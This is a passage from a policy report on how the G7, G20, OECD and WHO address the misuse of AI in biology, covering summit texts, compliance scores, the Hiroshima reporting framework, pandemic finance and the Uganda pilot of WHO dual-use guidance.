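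On the last day, leaders held a working session with AI executives. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, says this was the first time the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had joined a G7 session. The discussion covered access to frontier models and threats to national security, for which Bitter gives the example of cyberterrorism.

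There were good reasons to put cyberattacks first. Anthropic had developed Mythos to find software flaws so that defenders could fix them, and experts feared that attackers could exploit the same ability. The evidence of what models add to biological risk in practice was much weaker. But biological risk calls for preparation before the evidence is complete, because a successful attack could spread far beyond its first victims.

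### The American order and the "trusted partners"

A decision in Washington a few days earlier had changed the mood of the summit. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report of 17 June 2026, said that President Trump, citing national security, had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. Bitter instead says that the American government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two frontier models, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, but neither includes that explanation.

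Whichever account is right, America's allies realised that they could lose access to its most advanced technology "at a moment's notice", as Bertuzzi and colleagues reported. The order also showed that a national government can do much more than the G7. One government could make a company withdraw its models within days, while the G7 still relied on companies' own reports nearly three years after the Hiroshima code.

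G7 leaders responded by discussing a "trusted partners" scheme, which might give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models despite the restriction. According to The Straits Times, partners would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. In accounts that followed the summit, the scheme was still at an early stage. Macron expected progress on widening access within weeks, and in mid-July Bitter still described the scheme as a reported initiative. Neither account includes criteria for admission or details of who would decide.

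Such a scheme would be a real restriction, unlike anything in the Hiroshima code, but it would be poorly targeted at biological risk. Nationality is a poor indicator of whether someone intends to make a weapon, and the 2001 anthrax letters came from inside the United States. A biosecurity scheme would need to check each user's identity and purpose, including users in trusted countries. It would also have to give access to foreign scientists working on vaccines and foreign institutes that test models for dangerous abilities. The G7's plan for comparable risk assessments would be hard to carry out if one member could cut off the others' access overnight.

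Macron also announced a broader plan for a platform where democracies would develop common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security. Ministers were to finalise it in September. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that the digital ministers met online on 20 October, their first meeting as a group since May. They discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks that involve advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. In May they had planned to start discussing how to compare assessments, so they had moved only slightly closer to a shared method.

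G7 foreign ministers raised biological weapons again in November, when they met in Paris and gave advanced AI its own section in their joint declaration. The Turkish news report *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* says the ministers warned that hostile states or non-state actors could use AI models for cyberattacks and crime, or to acquire and develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. They called for stronger security and resilience in AI governance.

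The warning matters partly because it came from the ministers responsible for the Global Partnership, since foreign ministries run the weapons strand. They put the danger in writing six months after their digital colleagues did. They mentioned states as well as individuals and groups. The Hiroshima code's concern about lower barriers can easily obscure the risk from states, whose weapons programmes may have the laboratories and trained staff that a novice lacks. As reported, however, the passage sets no requirement for developers and assigns no work to the Global Partnership.

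### How well members keep their promises

The G7 has no inspectorate, but the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto publishes an outside assessment. It chooses some of the commitments from each summit and looks for evidence that each member acted on them. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers average these scores and convert the result to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%. If every member complied only partially, the G7 would score 50%.

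Kirton reports an average compliance score of 92% on AI commitments, against 78% for all subjects since the summits began, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The AI average is based on only four scores, from the 57 AI commitments that leaders made between 2018 and 2024.

| Summit | AI commitments | Commitment assessed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | 24 | Retraining and workforce development | 75% |
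| Biarritz, 2019 | 1 | Sharing research and good practice on AI | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | 1 | Rallying partners around human-centred AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | 6 | Setting up the Hiroshima Process | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | 25 | None | None |

Compliance is lower in the wider category of digital technology, AI and quantum computing. Scott, in *G7 France*, puts the average at 74% across 22 assessed commitments, slightly below the G7's overall average. Recent compliance is higher, at 97% for 2023 and 94% for 2024. Compliance with the six digital commitments assessed from the 2025 summit had reached 83% by December of that year, halfway to the next summit.

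Neither average is much evidence about biological risk. The perfect score for Hiroshima means that ministers set up the process as leaders had asked. It does not measure whether any developer tested a model for CBRN risk, and would have been the same if every company had ignored the code. The 2024 promise of responsible innovation where biotechnology and AI overlap is not among the four promises that produced the 92%. It would also be hard to score, because leaders did not say what a government must do to keep it.

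## The G20: shared principles and pandemic finance

The G20 consists of the G7 countries, China, Russia, India, Brazil, South Africa, seven other countries, the European Union and the African Union. IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* (2025) gives the full list. The members produce about 85% of the world's output and have two thirds of its people, according to myportal.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek article based on a Reuters report.

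Like the G7, the G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and a different member chairs it each year. But it began differently, as a forum for finance ministers and central bank governors. National leaders first met as the G20 nine years later, in 2008. The ministers and governors still run half of its work, known as the Finance Track. Leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, run the other half, which has included AI and health.

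Members adopt texts by consensus, so a single determined government can usually keep a sentence out, though it cannot always stop a whole declaration. The United States stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the leaders who attended adopted their declaration by consensus despite American attempts to prevent it. The G20's latest statement on AI therefore lacks the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

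### The AI texts

Trade and digital economy ministers adopted the G20 AI Principles in Tsukuba, Japan, in June 2019, drawing on principles the OECD had just agreed. In the document (G20, 2019), members "support" five principles for the people and organisations that build or use AI, covering inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. They only "take note" of its recommendations to governments.

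The safety principle comes closest to addressing biological risk. Under it, AI systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse", or other adverse conditions. Developers and users should keep records that allow others to trace a system's data and decisions, and should manage risks at every stage of its life. A request for help with a weapon is a foreseeable misuse, so the principle covers it in theory. But the ministers did not mention biology or weapons, and they did not name anyone to decide which risks are unreasonable.

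Leaders reaffirmed these principles in 2023, 2024 and 2025 without revising them. None of their three statements on AI mentions biological misuse.

| Text | Main points on AI | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles, June 2019 | Five principles for responsible AI | Not mentioned; "misuse" appears only in general terms |
| New Delhi declaration, September 2023 | "Pro-innovation" regulation that takes account of risk; AI for development | Not mentioned in the passages on AI, health or terrorism |
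| Rio de Janeiro declaration, November 2024 | Digital divides, workers' rights, disinformation | Not mentioned |
| Johannesburg declaration, November 2025 | Computing power, training and data for Africa | Not mentioned in the passages on AI, health or disasters |

The leaders' preference for general language does not fully explain the omission. In Rio, the G20 (2024) named particular harms from AI, including faster disinformation, hate speech and effects on copyright holders. Leaders also welcomed labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines on AI at work. In Johannesburg, the G20 (2025) welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative and recognised that disasters could be "human-made", but its examples were earthquakes, extreme heat, floods, droughts and wildfires.

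The G20 Research Group, which assesses compliance in the same way as its G7 counterpart, gave full marks to all 20 members it scored on a 2023 AI pledge, including China, Russia and the United States. The members had pledged to promote international cooperation and further discussion on governing AI. A government could do that by attending the AI summits, so the scores are weak evidence about safety and aren't evidence about biological risk at all.

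In 2024 the G20 agreed ten voluntary principles on the bioeconomy, meaning economic activity based on biological resources. They concern farming, forests and industry, but they are the closest the G20 has come to addressing biosecurity. Under the sixth principle, the bioeconomy should develop through "safe, secure and responsible use of science", with scientific assessment of its risks. MercoPress (2024) also quotes a promise to exchange experience on biosafety and other subjects. "Biosafety" here may refer mainly to genetically modified crops, as it does in environmental treaties. The principles impose no duties on laboratories or DNA suppliers.

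### Paying for pandemic preparedness

The G20 has done more on health, where it helps to have finance ministers involved. Health ministers may know what a country needs to detect an outbreak, but they rarely control the budget. The Joint Finance-Health Task Force, which G20 leaders created in 2021, brings together officials from both ministries.

Much of the task force's work concerns how to find money quickly once an outbreak begins. For the New Delhi summit, the WHO and the World Bank mapped the sources of emergency finance and the gaps between them. They also worked with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Investment Bank on a framework for estimating how badly a pandemic would damage economies. By the Johannesburg summit, the task force had an operational "playbook" for financing a response, and finance and health officials had rehearsed the process in simulation exercises.

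This preparation would help whether an outbreak came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack, because hospitals would need staff and supplies in each case. In New Delhi, the G20 (2023) also asked the task force to keep assessing the economic risks from "evolving pandemic threats". That remit is broad enough to cover attacks and could include a pathogen made with the help of AI, although the leaders did not mention such a pathogen.

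The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, gives low- and middle-income countries grants to prepare for outbreaks by funding disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Countries compete for the grants through calls for proposals rather than receiving a fixed share. The first call had ended by the New Delhi summit, where leaders said they expected a second by the end of 2023. They also stressed the need for new donors and for co-investment, in which others add money to the Fund's own. In Rio they supported a new fundraising goal without stating the amount, and in both Rio and Johannesburg they encouraged contributions from a wider range of donors.

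Laboratory grants are the part of the Pandemic Fund's work most relevant to biosafety and biosecurity. A laboratory that tests for dangerous diseases has to keep samples, and money to improve it can also pay for sealed cabinets, locked storage and staff training. G20 leaders have not asked the Fund to set aside money for these. The G7's Global Partnership explicitly aims to keep dangerous organisms away from people who would misuse them. The Pandemic Fund might finance similar equipment, but its purpose is to find outbreaks early, and a laboratory can become much better at that without becoming more secure.

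The leaders' latest wording also raises doubts about the task force's future. In Johannesburg they agreed on the importance of "safeguarding" its technical work and on continuing, "as needed", to discuss how it should evolve. Governments do not usually talk about safeguarding a group's work when its future is settled. The leaders also described countries' own budgets as the main source of money for preparedness, which is hardest for the poorest countries.

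### The American presidency of 2026

The United States took over the G20 presidency nine days after the Johannesburg declaration. According to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*, the State Department promised to return the group to its core mission of economic growth. It set three priorities: reducing regulatory burdens, securing affordable energy, and promoting technology and innovation. It also said it would not invite South Africa's government to any G20 meeting during the year.

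According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American government cut the number of working groups from 16 to four and dropped climate finance and inequality from the core agenda. AI remains, with advanced manufacturing, a field in which members should pioneer innovation. Health is not among the three priorities.

AI remains on the agenda, but that does little for biosecurity. A presidency whose finance agenda centres on removing regulation is unlikely to sponsor new checks on AI developers or DNA suppliers. It could still sponsor measures it considers matters of national security, since the same government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. The State Department has named security and economic growth as the summit's two subjects, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami*, but the brief announcement does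 not mention weapons or AI.

Leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that President Trump's family owns. In late November it was still unclear whether President Putin would accept the invitation, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, expected delegations from 34 countries.

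Myportal.gr reported that the government had not invited the heads of the IMF or the World Bank, although the IMF's Kristalina Georgieva had attended every G20 summit since 2019 and the World Bank's Ajay Banga every one since he took office in 2023. Banga's absence would not stop the Pandemic Fund from making grants, but the Fund needs donors, and the head of the World Bank, which hosts it, would not be at the meeting.

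### Why biological misuse is missing

One possible explanation is that the G20 contains too many rivals to discuss weapons. In New Delhi, members recognised that the group was "not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues", and recorded "different views and assessments" of the war in Ukraine. The timing of the Hiroshima code of conduct supports this explanation. All seven G7 countries accepted the New Delhi declaration, which included a general paragraph on AI. Just over seven weeks later, without China and Russia, they published a code that named CBRN risks.

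Yet the need for consensus has not kept nuclear weapons out of G20 declarations. The New Delhi declaration, which Russia accepted, describes the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons as "inadmissible", and in Rio, leaders recommitted themselves to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. China has sometimes been willing to discuss AI's biological risks. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expresses concern about biotechnology, less than two months after New Delhi. Russia did not sign at Bletchley, so its position might be the obstacle in the G20, but the published G20 texts do not record what any member proposed or blocked.

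The other explanation is that members leave the subject to organisations with scientists and inspectors. This fits how the G20 usually works. Leaders placed the WHO at the centre of global health in 2023 and reaffirmed its coordinating role in 2024. They also recognised a role for the United Nations in AI. In finance, they rely on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering.

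The G20 already deals indirectly with biological weapons through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Leaders in New Delhi and Johannesburg supported the FATF's work against "proliferation financing", which means paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They could agree on this because it concerns banks and payments, where the G20 has long experience, and because another body had already written the rules.

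Delegation explains why the G20 has no detailed rule on the misuse of AI in biology, but it does not fully explain the group's silence, because leaders could express concern without laboratory expertise. When the G20 hands a problem to another organisation, it normally names the problem first, as leaders did with drug-resistant infections, mpox and crypto-assets. They have not asked the WHO or anyone else to deal with the misuse of AI in biology.

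The choice of host probably explains part of the gap. Four developing countries held the presidency in succession from 2022 to 2025 and used it mainly to promote development, access to technology and reform of international institutions. The United States then narrowed the agenda. A subject can be missing because no host has pressed for it, even if no member would have opposed it. Rivalry between members would matter more if a host tried to go beyond stating a shared concern and proposed inspections or limits on particular companies.

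### What the G20 can do that the G7 cannot

A G7 rule on DNA orders or AI models would leave out China, whose companies release some of the most capable open-weight models, as well as India, Brazil and South Korea. The G20 can ask all of these governments to accept the same minimum rules, including those that would resent adopting rules written by seven rich countries.

In New Delhi, G20 leaders endorsed the Financial Stability Board's recommendations on crypto-assets and asked for consistent global implementation "to avoid regulatory arbitrage", in which businesses move to wherever the rules are weakest. The same problem arises with synthetic DNA. G20 leaders could support a common screening standard in much the same words and leave the technical details to the body that maintains it.

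The history of the FATF suggests how such a standard might spread. The G7 founded it in 1989, and the G20 now supports a much wider network in which countries review one another's compliance. A biological equivalent would be harder to build. Banks already keep detailed records and answer to regulators, whereas many countries have no regulator for DNA suppliers. Governments have also not yet agreed on how to measure whether an AI model is dangerous.

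The G20 could make faster progress through funding. Its members could press the Pandemic Fund to require a biosafety and biosecurity plan with every laboratory grant, which would give each recipient a specific duty and the Fund a reason to check. They could also ask finance and health officials to practise responding to a deliberate outbreak in their next simulation. Neither step would require Russia and the United States to agree about any country's weapons programme.

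The next two hosts, Britain in 2027 and South Korea in 2028, have some reason to try, because the AI summits they held at Bletchley Park and Seoul produced the only two main summit texts that mention biological risk. An official familiar with Britain's plans listed debt, reform of the international financial system, private investment and development banks as possible priorities for its presidency. Britain does intend to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to its summit in Manchester, so the World Bank, which hosts the Pandemic Fund, should take part again.

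## The OECD: principles, reporting and technology assessment

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a permanent staff, unlike the G7 and the G20. Its secretariat in Paris collects data, writes reports and supports committees of officials from about 40 member countries, most of them rich. China, India and Brazil are not members, although the OECD (2026) says it works with over 100 countries.

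OECD members can take binding decisions, but on AI they have adopted a recommendation, which creates no legal duty. The OECD relies mostly on comparing countries: its staff publish data on what each one does, and officials from some members review another member's policies. These comparisons may embarrass a government into changing its policies, but the OECD cannot fine governments or companies.

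The OECD has worked this way on biology for years. Its earlier recommendations cover human biobanks, genetic testing and the licensing of genetic inventions. It also issued guidelines in 2007 for biological resource centres, which store and supply material such as microbes and cells.

### The AI Principles and misuse

OECD members adopted their AI Principles in May 2019, a month before the G20 adopted its own version, and revised them in May 2024. The safety principle, like the G20's, covers foreseeable misuse without mentioning biology or weapons. Companies that test whether their models can help with biological weapons can foresee that kind of misuse.

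The principles also apply to all AI systems, including protein-design tools, whereas the promises companies made in Seoul covered only general-purpose models.

When OECD members revised the AI Principles in 2024, they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This provision is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which developers cannot recall, but members did not settle whether developers should therefore keep some models closed.

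### Who reports under the Hiroshima code

When the G7 published its code of conduct for AI developers, it had no way to find out whether anyone was following it. In 2024 it asked the OECD to develop a way to check, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025, and it publishes organisations' answers in full.

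By the end of November 2026, the OECD's *Browse Reports* page listed 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. They came from just over 40 organisations, many of which had filed twice. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere filed reports in 2026, as did the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The OECD wanted this breadth, and in May 2026 it launched a shorter version 2.0 of the scheme for smaller firms and for organisations that use AI without developing models. A transport operator has little to report about biological weapons, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much of the biological risk the scheme covers.

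The list omits xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades for safety in July 2026. DeepSeek may have been ineligible, because the OECD accepts reports only from organisations in certain jurisdictions. That explanation is weaker for xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French. Because the scheme is voluntary, it tends to attract companies that already have precautions to report, and the companies whose precautions most need explaining can stay out.

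The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participating organisations to file at least once every 12 months. By the end of November 2026, at least eight of those that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had gone more than a year without filing again.

### What the OECD asks about biological risk

The G7 named CBRN weapons in the first action of its code of conduct, but the OECD left them out of its original reporting questions. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* required companies to explain how they classified risks and looked for misuse, and a company could answer every question without mentioning biology.

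The newer questions are more direct. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* begins with a list of ways to classify risk, and companies tick those they use. One option is to set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, with CBRN listed as the first example, then cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy. A tick doesn't show whether a company has a threshold for biology, because a company with a threshold only for cyberattacks could tick the same box.

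The written question that follows is more useful. Companies have to explain how they decide that a severe risk is "unreasonable", a word OECD members left undefined in the AI Principles. The OECD invites them to give examples and describe how their safeguards increase with a model's capability. It also asks whether outsiders test the models, whether government AI safety institutes take part, and what evidence the company needs before releasing a model. Good answers would cover most of what a company does about biological risk, but a company without formal thresholds may describe its general decision-making instead.

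Two leading developers' answers in 2025 show how differently companies can treat the same form. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists help with chemical and biological attacks among the risks to which the company pays particular attention. OpenAI evaluates models for dual-use abilities, including biological ones, and sorts them by level. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The report also mentions the company's work with an American standards group on biological risk and its testing agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes.

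Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains nothing specific about biology. Most of its answers refer readers to a section of Anthropic's own Transparency Hub. A separate Anthropic text on its voluntary commitments describes capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, which trigger stronger security and limits on deployment. A common reporting form is supposed to let readers compare companies side by side, which they cannot do if one company answers with links. A company can also change a linked page later without the change showing in the report it filed.

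### Reporting without an audit

OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The only penalty is removal from the OECD's list of participants, which the OECD can impose if an organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The published rules include no procedure for discovering either.

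The lack of checks limits what the OECD can learn from its own scheme. After the first round, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) drew on submissions from 20 organisations and concluded that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. The submissions are evidence only that larger firms describe more advanced practices. These firms may well have such practices, but they also have more staff to write the descriptions.

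Unaudited reports can still do some good. Filling in the form may lead a company to notice that nobody is responsible for a decision, or that two departments understand a policy differently. The *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, says that participants reported similar internal benefits, although companies that chose to take part are likely to speak well of it. A published answer also makes it easier to hold the company to account later, because it is easier to show that a company broke a written rule than that it was careless.

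Comparing reports can help improve them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common standard for describing chemical and biological tests. The companies published these reports alongside the models and did not use the OECD's form. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked, so every company could have disclosed more by copying its rivals. The comparison required no access to the models, but the reports alone could not establish whether the companies had run the tests well.

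Biological risk also limits how much companies can publish about their tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes several leading developers, describes the trade-off. Detailed results help other researchers repeat a test and give the public more reason to trust it, but they may also draw attention to ways of misusing AI. A company can cite this danger in good faith or to hide a weak test, and an outsider reading the public version cannot tell which.

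An inspector who sees the full results in confidence would avoid most of this problem. The OECD's rules already give it limited room to play this role, because they let it request supporting information that it does not publish. But it would need staff who can judge a biological test, and governments would have to drop the rule that the secretariat does not assess the substance of what companies submit. Companies might then stop volunteering, since the scheme's wide membership depends partly on its light requirements.

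### The papers on synthetic biology

The OECD's other work on the subject, by its science policy staff, concerns synthetic biology, the use of engineering methods to design or change living systems for useful purposes. Over sixty experts met regularly in 2023 and 2024 to discuss where the field was going and where policy could help. *Synthetic biology in focus* (Robinson and Nadal, 2025) brings together their discussions.

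The OECD next published a technology assessment, a study of where a technology stands, how it might develop and what governments could do about it. *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* (2025) uses case studies to examine how researchers are combining synthetic biology with large language models and robotics. Its policy options include measures on biosafety and biosecurity, data supply and human oversight. Human oversight also matters for security because it determines whether a person sees an experiment before a machine carries it out.

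The OECD recommended more work on monitoring the technology, adapting regulation and cooperating internationally, because these subjects mattered and the uncertainty was high. At a webinar on the assessment, *A forward look at synthetic biology and AI convergence* (2026), it was still asking where to focus its efforts.

The OECD's *Anticipatory governance for responsible innovation in synthetic biology*, published in May 2026, compared five kinds of policy instrument across member and partner countries: national strategies, funding, regulation, public consultation and expert advisory bodies. It found that many governments had written responsible innovation into their strategies without fully building it into funding rules or regulation. Regulators also struggled with products that span sectors, so some duties overlapped and others were assigned to no one.

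The OECD concluded that many relevant policy instruments already exist and that the central challenge is to make them work together. That is plausible for innovation policy as a whole, but it fits biosecurity less well, because many countries have no regulator for DNA suppliers and better coordination cannot substitute for one.

In the OECD's summary, Robinson and Nadal say that uneven regulatory capacity across countries may create "weak links" in global biosecurity. This is the paper's most important point for international policy. A country may have good laws but too few trained people to inspect laboratories or check suppliers. Customers refused by stricter suppliers could order from such a country, and an outbreak there could spread to countries with strict rules.

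This worry is reasonable, but it rests on expert judgement. The OECD says it "may" happen and does not rank countries by capacity. Because of its membership, the OECD also knows most about rich countries, while the shortage of inspectors is probably worst in poorer ones, where the G7's Global Partnership and the Pandemic Fund do more of their work.

The paper's policy considerations on biosecurity are too general for a laboratory or company to work out from them what it has to do. The paper says governments should adapt regulation as technology changes "while maintaining robust biosafety and biosecurity safeguards", and cooperate on risks that cross borders.

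### Anticipatory governance and automated laboratories

Both papers use the OECD's five-part 2024 framework for anticipatory governance, which means preparing for a technology's effects before they cause harm. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and an AI system uses the results to recommend the next ones. Such laboratories are a good case to try the framework on, because they could replace some of the practical skill that a novice lacks. The last column of the table illustrates how a government might apply each part.

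| Part of the framework | General aim | Possible use for automated laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding values | Build public aims into innovation throughout | Require grant holders to keep records and have a person approve sensitive experiments |
| Strategic intelligence | Study where a technology is heading | Track how many such laboratories exist and what they can do without staff |
| Stakeholder engagement | Involve companies, researchers and the public early and continuously | Consult operators, DNA suppliers and biosecurity specialists before writing rules |
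| Agile regulation | Adapt rules as the technology changes | Try out customer checks with a few operators, then revise them |
| International cooperation | Share knowledge and coordinate rules | Agree on equivalent checks, so that a customer refused in one country cannot simply go to another |

There is a case for regulating early. According to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*, full automation is too expensive and complex for most laboratories, so a regulator could begin with a small number of operators. The article also describes a model in which laboratories automate one stage at a time. A rule that applied only to fully automated laboratories would not cover these, and might encourage an operator to leave one step to a person to avoid the rule. It would be safer to base the rule on what outside customers can have the laboratory do.

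Governments pursuing agile regulation often use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under supervision while officials learn what rules it needs. This works well when mistakes are small and reversible, but a mistake with a dangerous organism might be large and irreversible. A government would therefore do better to set the checks on customers and organisms in advance and experiment with paperwork, reporting and inspection methods.

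The framework does not specify who should be able to use the laboratory or which experiments a government should forbid, so a country could follow all five parts and still write a weak rule.

### Biosecurity inside an innovation agenda

Critics can object that the OECD treats biosecurity as one item on an agenda whose main purpose is growth, and the OECD's own language supports them. A leaflet on its *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) lists growth and job creation among the goals of the OECD's work on science and technology policy. The OECD's *Synthetic biology* (2025) announced plans for a formal recommendation on responsible innovation in the field, which would help people to "drive forward impactful innovation" while reducing potential risks. An organisation with these aims may favour speed when it conflicts with safety.

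In the 2026 paper, the OECD also argues that harms that build up slowly, such as ecological damage from engineered organisms, may be as serious as a single catastrophe. This may be right, but a ministry with one small budget for "responsible innovation" could spend all of it on ecological and ethical questions and leave nothing for work on deliberate misuse.

Economic and science ministries listen to the OECD because it shares their aims. These ministries pay for research, support new companies and decide which technologies deserve public investment. Diplomats who negotiate on weapons usually control none of that money. Officials who would ignore a warning about germ warfare may read a paper on building a successful biotechnology industry and find the biosecurity advice in it. There is some evidence that the OECD's advice influences policy, since ministers endorsed the 2024 framework and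 the European Commission soon took it up in its research policy.

But the OECD's own survey also shows that this attention has achieved little so far. Principles appear in national strategies, but much less in the rules that laboratories must follow. Members could use the planned recommendation to narrow that gap by agreeing that any laboratory receiving public research money must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The recommendation would remain soft law, but research ministries could make this requirement binding on laboratories through grant contracts, without waiting for a treaty or a new regulator.

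## The World Health Organization: guidance on dual-use research

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Almost every country is a member, including China, India and Brazil. The largest exception is the United States, which left in January 2026.

Most of the WHO's influence comes from its technical knowledge. Health ministries look to it for advice on vaccines, outbreaks and laboratory practice. It has no authority over AI companies, and it does not check whether countries have biological weapons. On dual-use research, the WHO's *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* describes a supporting role for staff, who help governments raise awareness, reduce risks and turn expert knowledge into practical tools.

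### Guidance and binding rules

WHO members can adopt binding rules at their annual meeting, the World Health Assembly. The main example is the International Health Regulations, whose present version dates from 2005. Under these rules, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak or other event that might become an international emergency. The duty applies whatever the cause, including accidents and attacks. Governments must also maintain a basic ability to detect and respond to disease.

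The Regulations would therefore apply if someone released a pathogen designed with AI, but only once there was an event to report. They do not require governments to restrict software, and the WHO cannot fine a government that reports late.

Members adopted a second binding instrument, the pandemic agreement, in 2025, but no country can ratify it yet. The WHO's publications on dual-use research, laboratory biosecurity and AI are all guidance, which governments and laboratories do not have to follow.

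### The 2022 framework

The WHO's main text on misuse is its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022). It deals with "biorisk", the chance that an accident or misuse in the life sciences will harm people, animals, plants or the environment. The WHO divides biorisk management into three pillars: laboratory biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and oversight of dual-use research. Oversight means examining what a project might reveal or create, and whether someone could use the results to cause harm. This pillar matters most for AI because the dangerous product of a project may be knowledge. Even a physically secure laboratory can publish a method, dataset or model that helps someone elsewhere cause harm.

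Much of biology could be misused, so the WHO also uses a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. It covers peaceful research that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. Reviewers can use the category to decide which projects need close attention.

The framework addresses ten groups, including governments, scientists, funders, publishers, educators and companies. It has a checklist for each group except educators, standard-setting bodies and international organisations. The framework also sets out nine values and principles, a six-step method for putting it into practice, and seven scenarios, on subjects such as gene therapy and DNA synthesis, that institutions can use to practise making decisions. Three case studies examine real research on dangerous viruses, including the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

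AI developers are not one of the ten groups. A company that trains a protein-design model could use the private-sector checklist, and a university team could use the one for scientists, but they may not realise that the framework concerns them.

The framework deals directly with biological misuse, unlike most of the summit and G20 texts. But the WHO does not inspect anyone who says they follow it, and describes the framework as a starting point that each country will have to adapt.

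### The Uganda pilot

Uganda volunteered to try adapting the WHO's global guidance framework. The country is prone to outbreaks of Ebola, Marburg virus and other diseases that spread from animals, and its disease surveillance has left it with stored collections of dangerous organisms. The WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024), written with the prime minister's office, warns that these collections are a risk without proper containment and control over access. Donors who pay for surveillance, including the Pandemic Fund, can therefore increase the amount of material a country has to secure.

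The six-month pilot began in October 2023 with money from Canada's foreign ministry. Organisers first surveyed 36 institutions, including government agencies, universities, healthcare providers and drug companies. Eighty per cent did not know the framework, and only two institutions had received training on it. More than half of respondents reported a low understanding of dual-use research, although 67% of the institutions had been doing research for over ten years.

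Ordinary laboratory precautions were stronger. Respondents generally understood biosafety and biosecurity, and said their institutions had biosafety officers, containment procedures and limits on access to biological materials. The weakness was in the third pillar, which requires laboratories to consider the consequences of their results as well as the safety of their samples.

The WHO reports that 83% of survey respondents believed their organisations were doing dual-use research. The questionnaire had asked about dual-use research *of concern*, a much narrower category, and many respondents were new to both terms. The figure shows how confusing the terms are, but it is a poor estimate of how much risky research takes place in Uganda.

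Organisers then held three workshops, with 160 participants in total. At the first, people from health, agriculture, defence and other sectors drafted a plan. At the second, technical specialists refined it, and at the third, senior officials discussed who should lead the work.

| Gap found | Response agreed or proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of the framework or of dual-use research | Workshops, and a proposal to require WHO training before approving research projects | 160 workshop places; the training rule remained a proposal |
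| No law for monitoring dual-use research | Pass a biosafety and biosecurity bill more quickly | The bill was still in the legislative process at a later military workshop |
| No lead agency | Give the lead to the science ministry, with the national science council as technical authority | The minister accepted the role |
| Dependence on foreign donors for biosafety and biosecurity | Seek money for dual-use oversight | The pilot's budget covered only introducing the framework and raising awareness |

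The clearest result was that a minister took responsibility. The WHO also says the pilot led to "more proactive measures" against biosecurity threats, but its account includes no second survey and no example of a laboratory that changed or stopped a project, so the claim needs more evidence.

Progress since then appears slow. According to a press release carried by ThePrint, the framework was expected to be fully operational by 2025. *Uganda Moves to Strengthen Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, an undated article from Uganda's armed forces (UPDF), describes a later workshop where an officer was still calling for faster legislation. He considered the bill central to meeting the country's treaty obligations.

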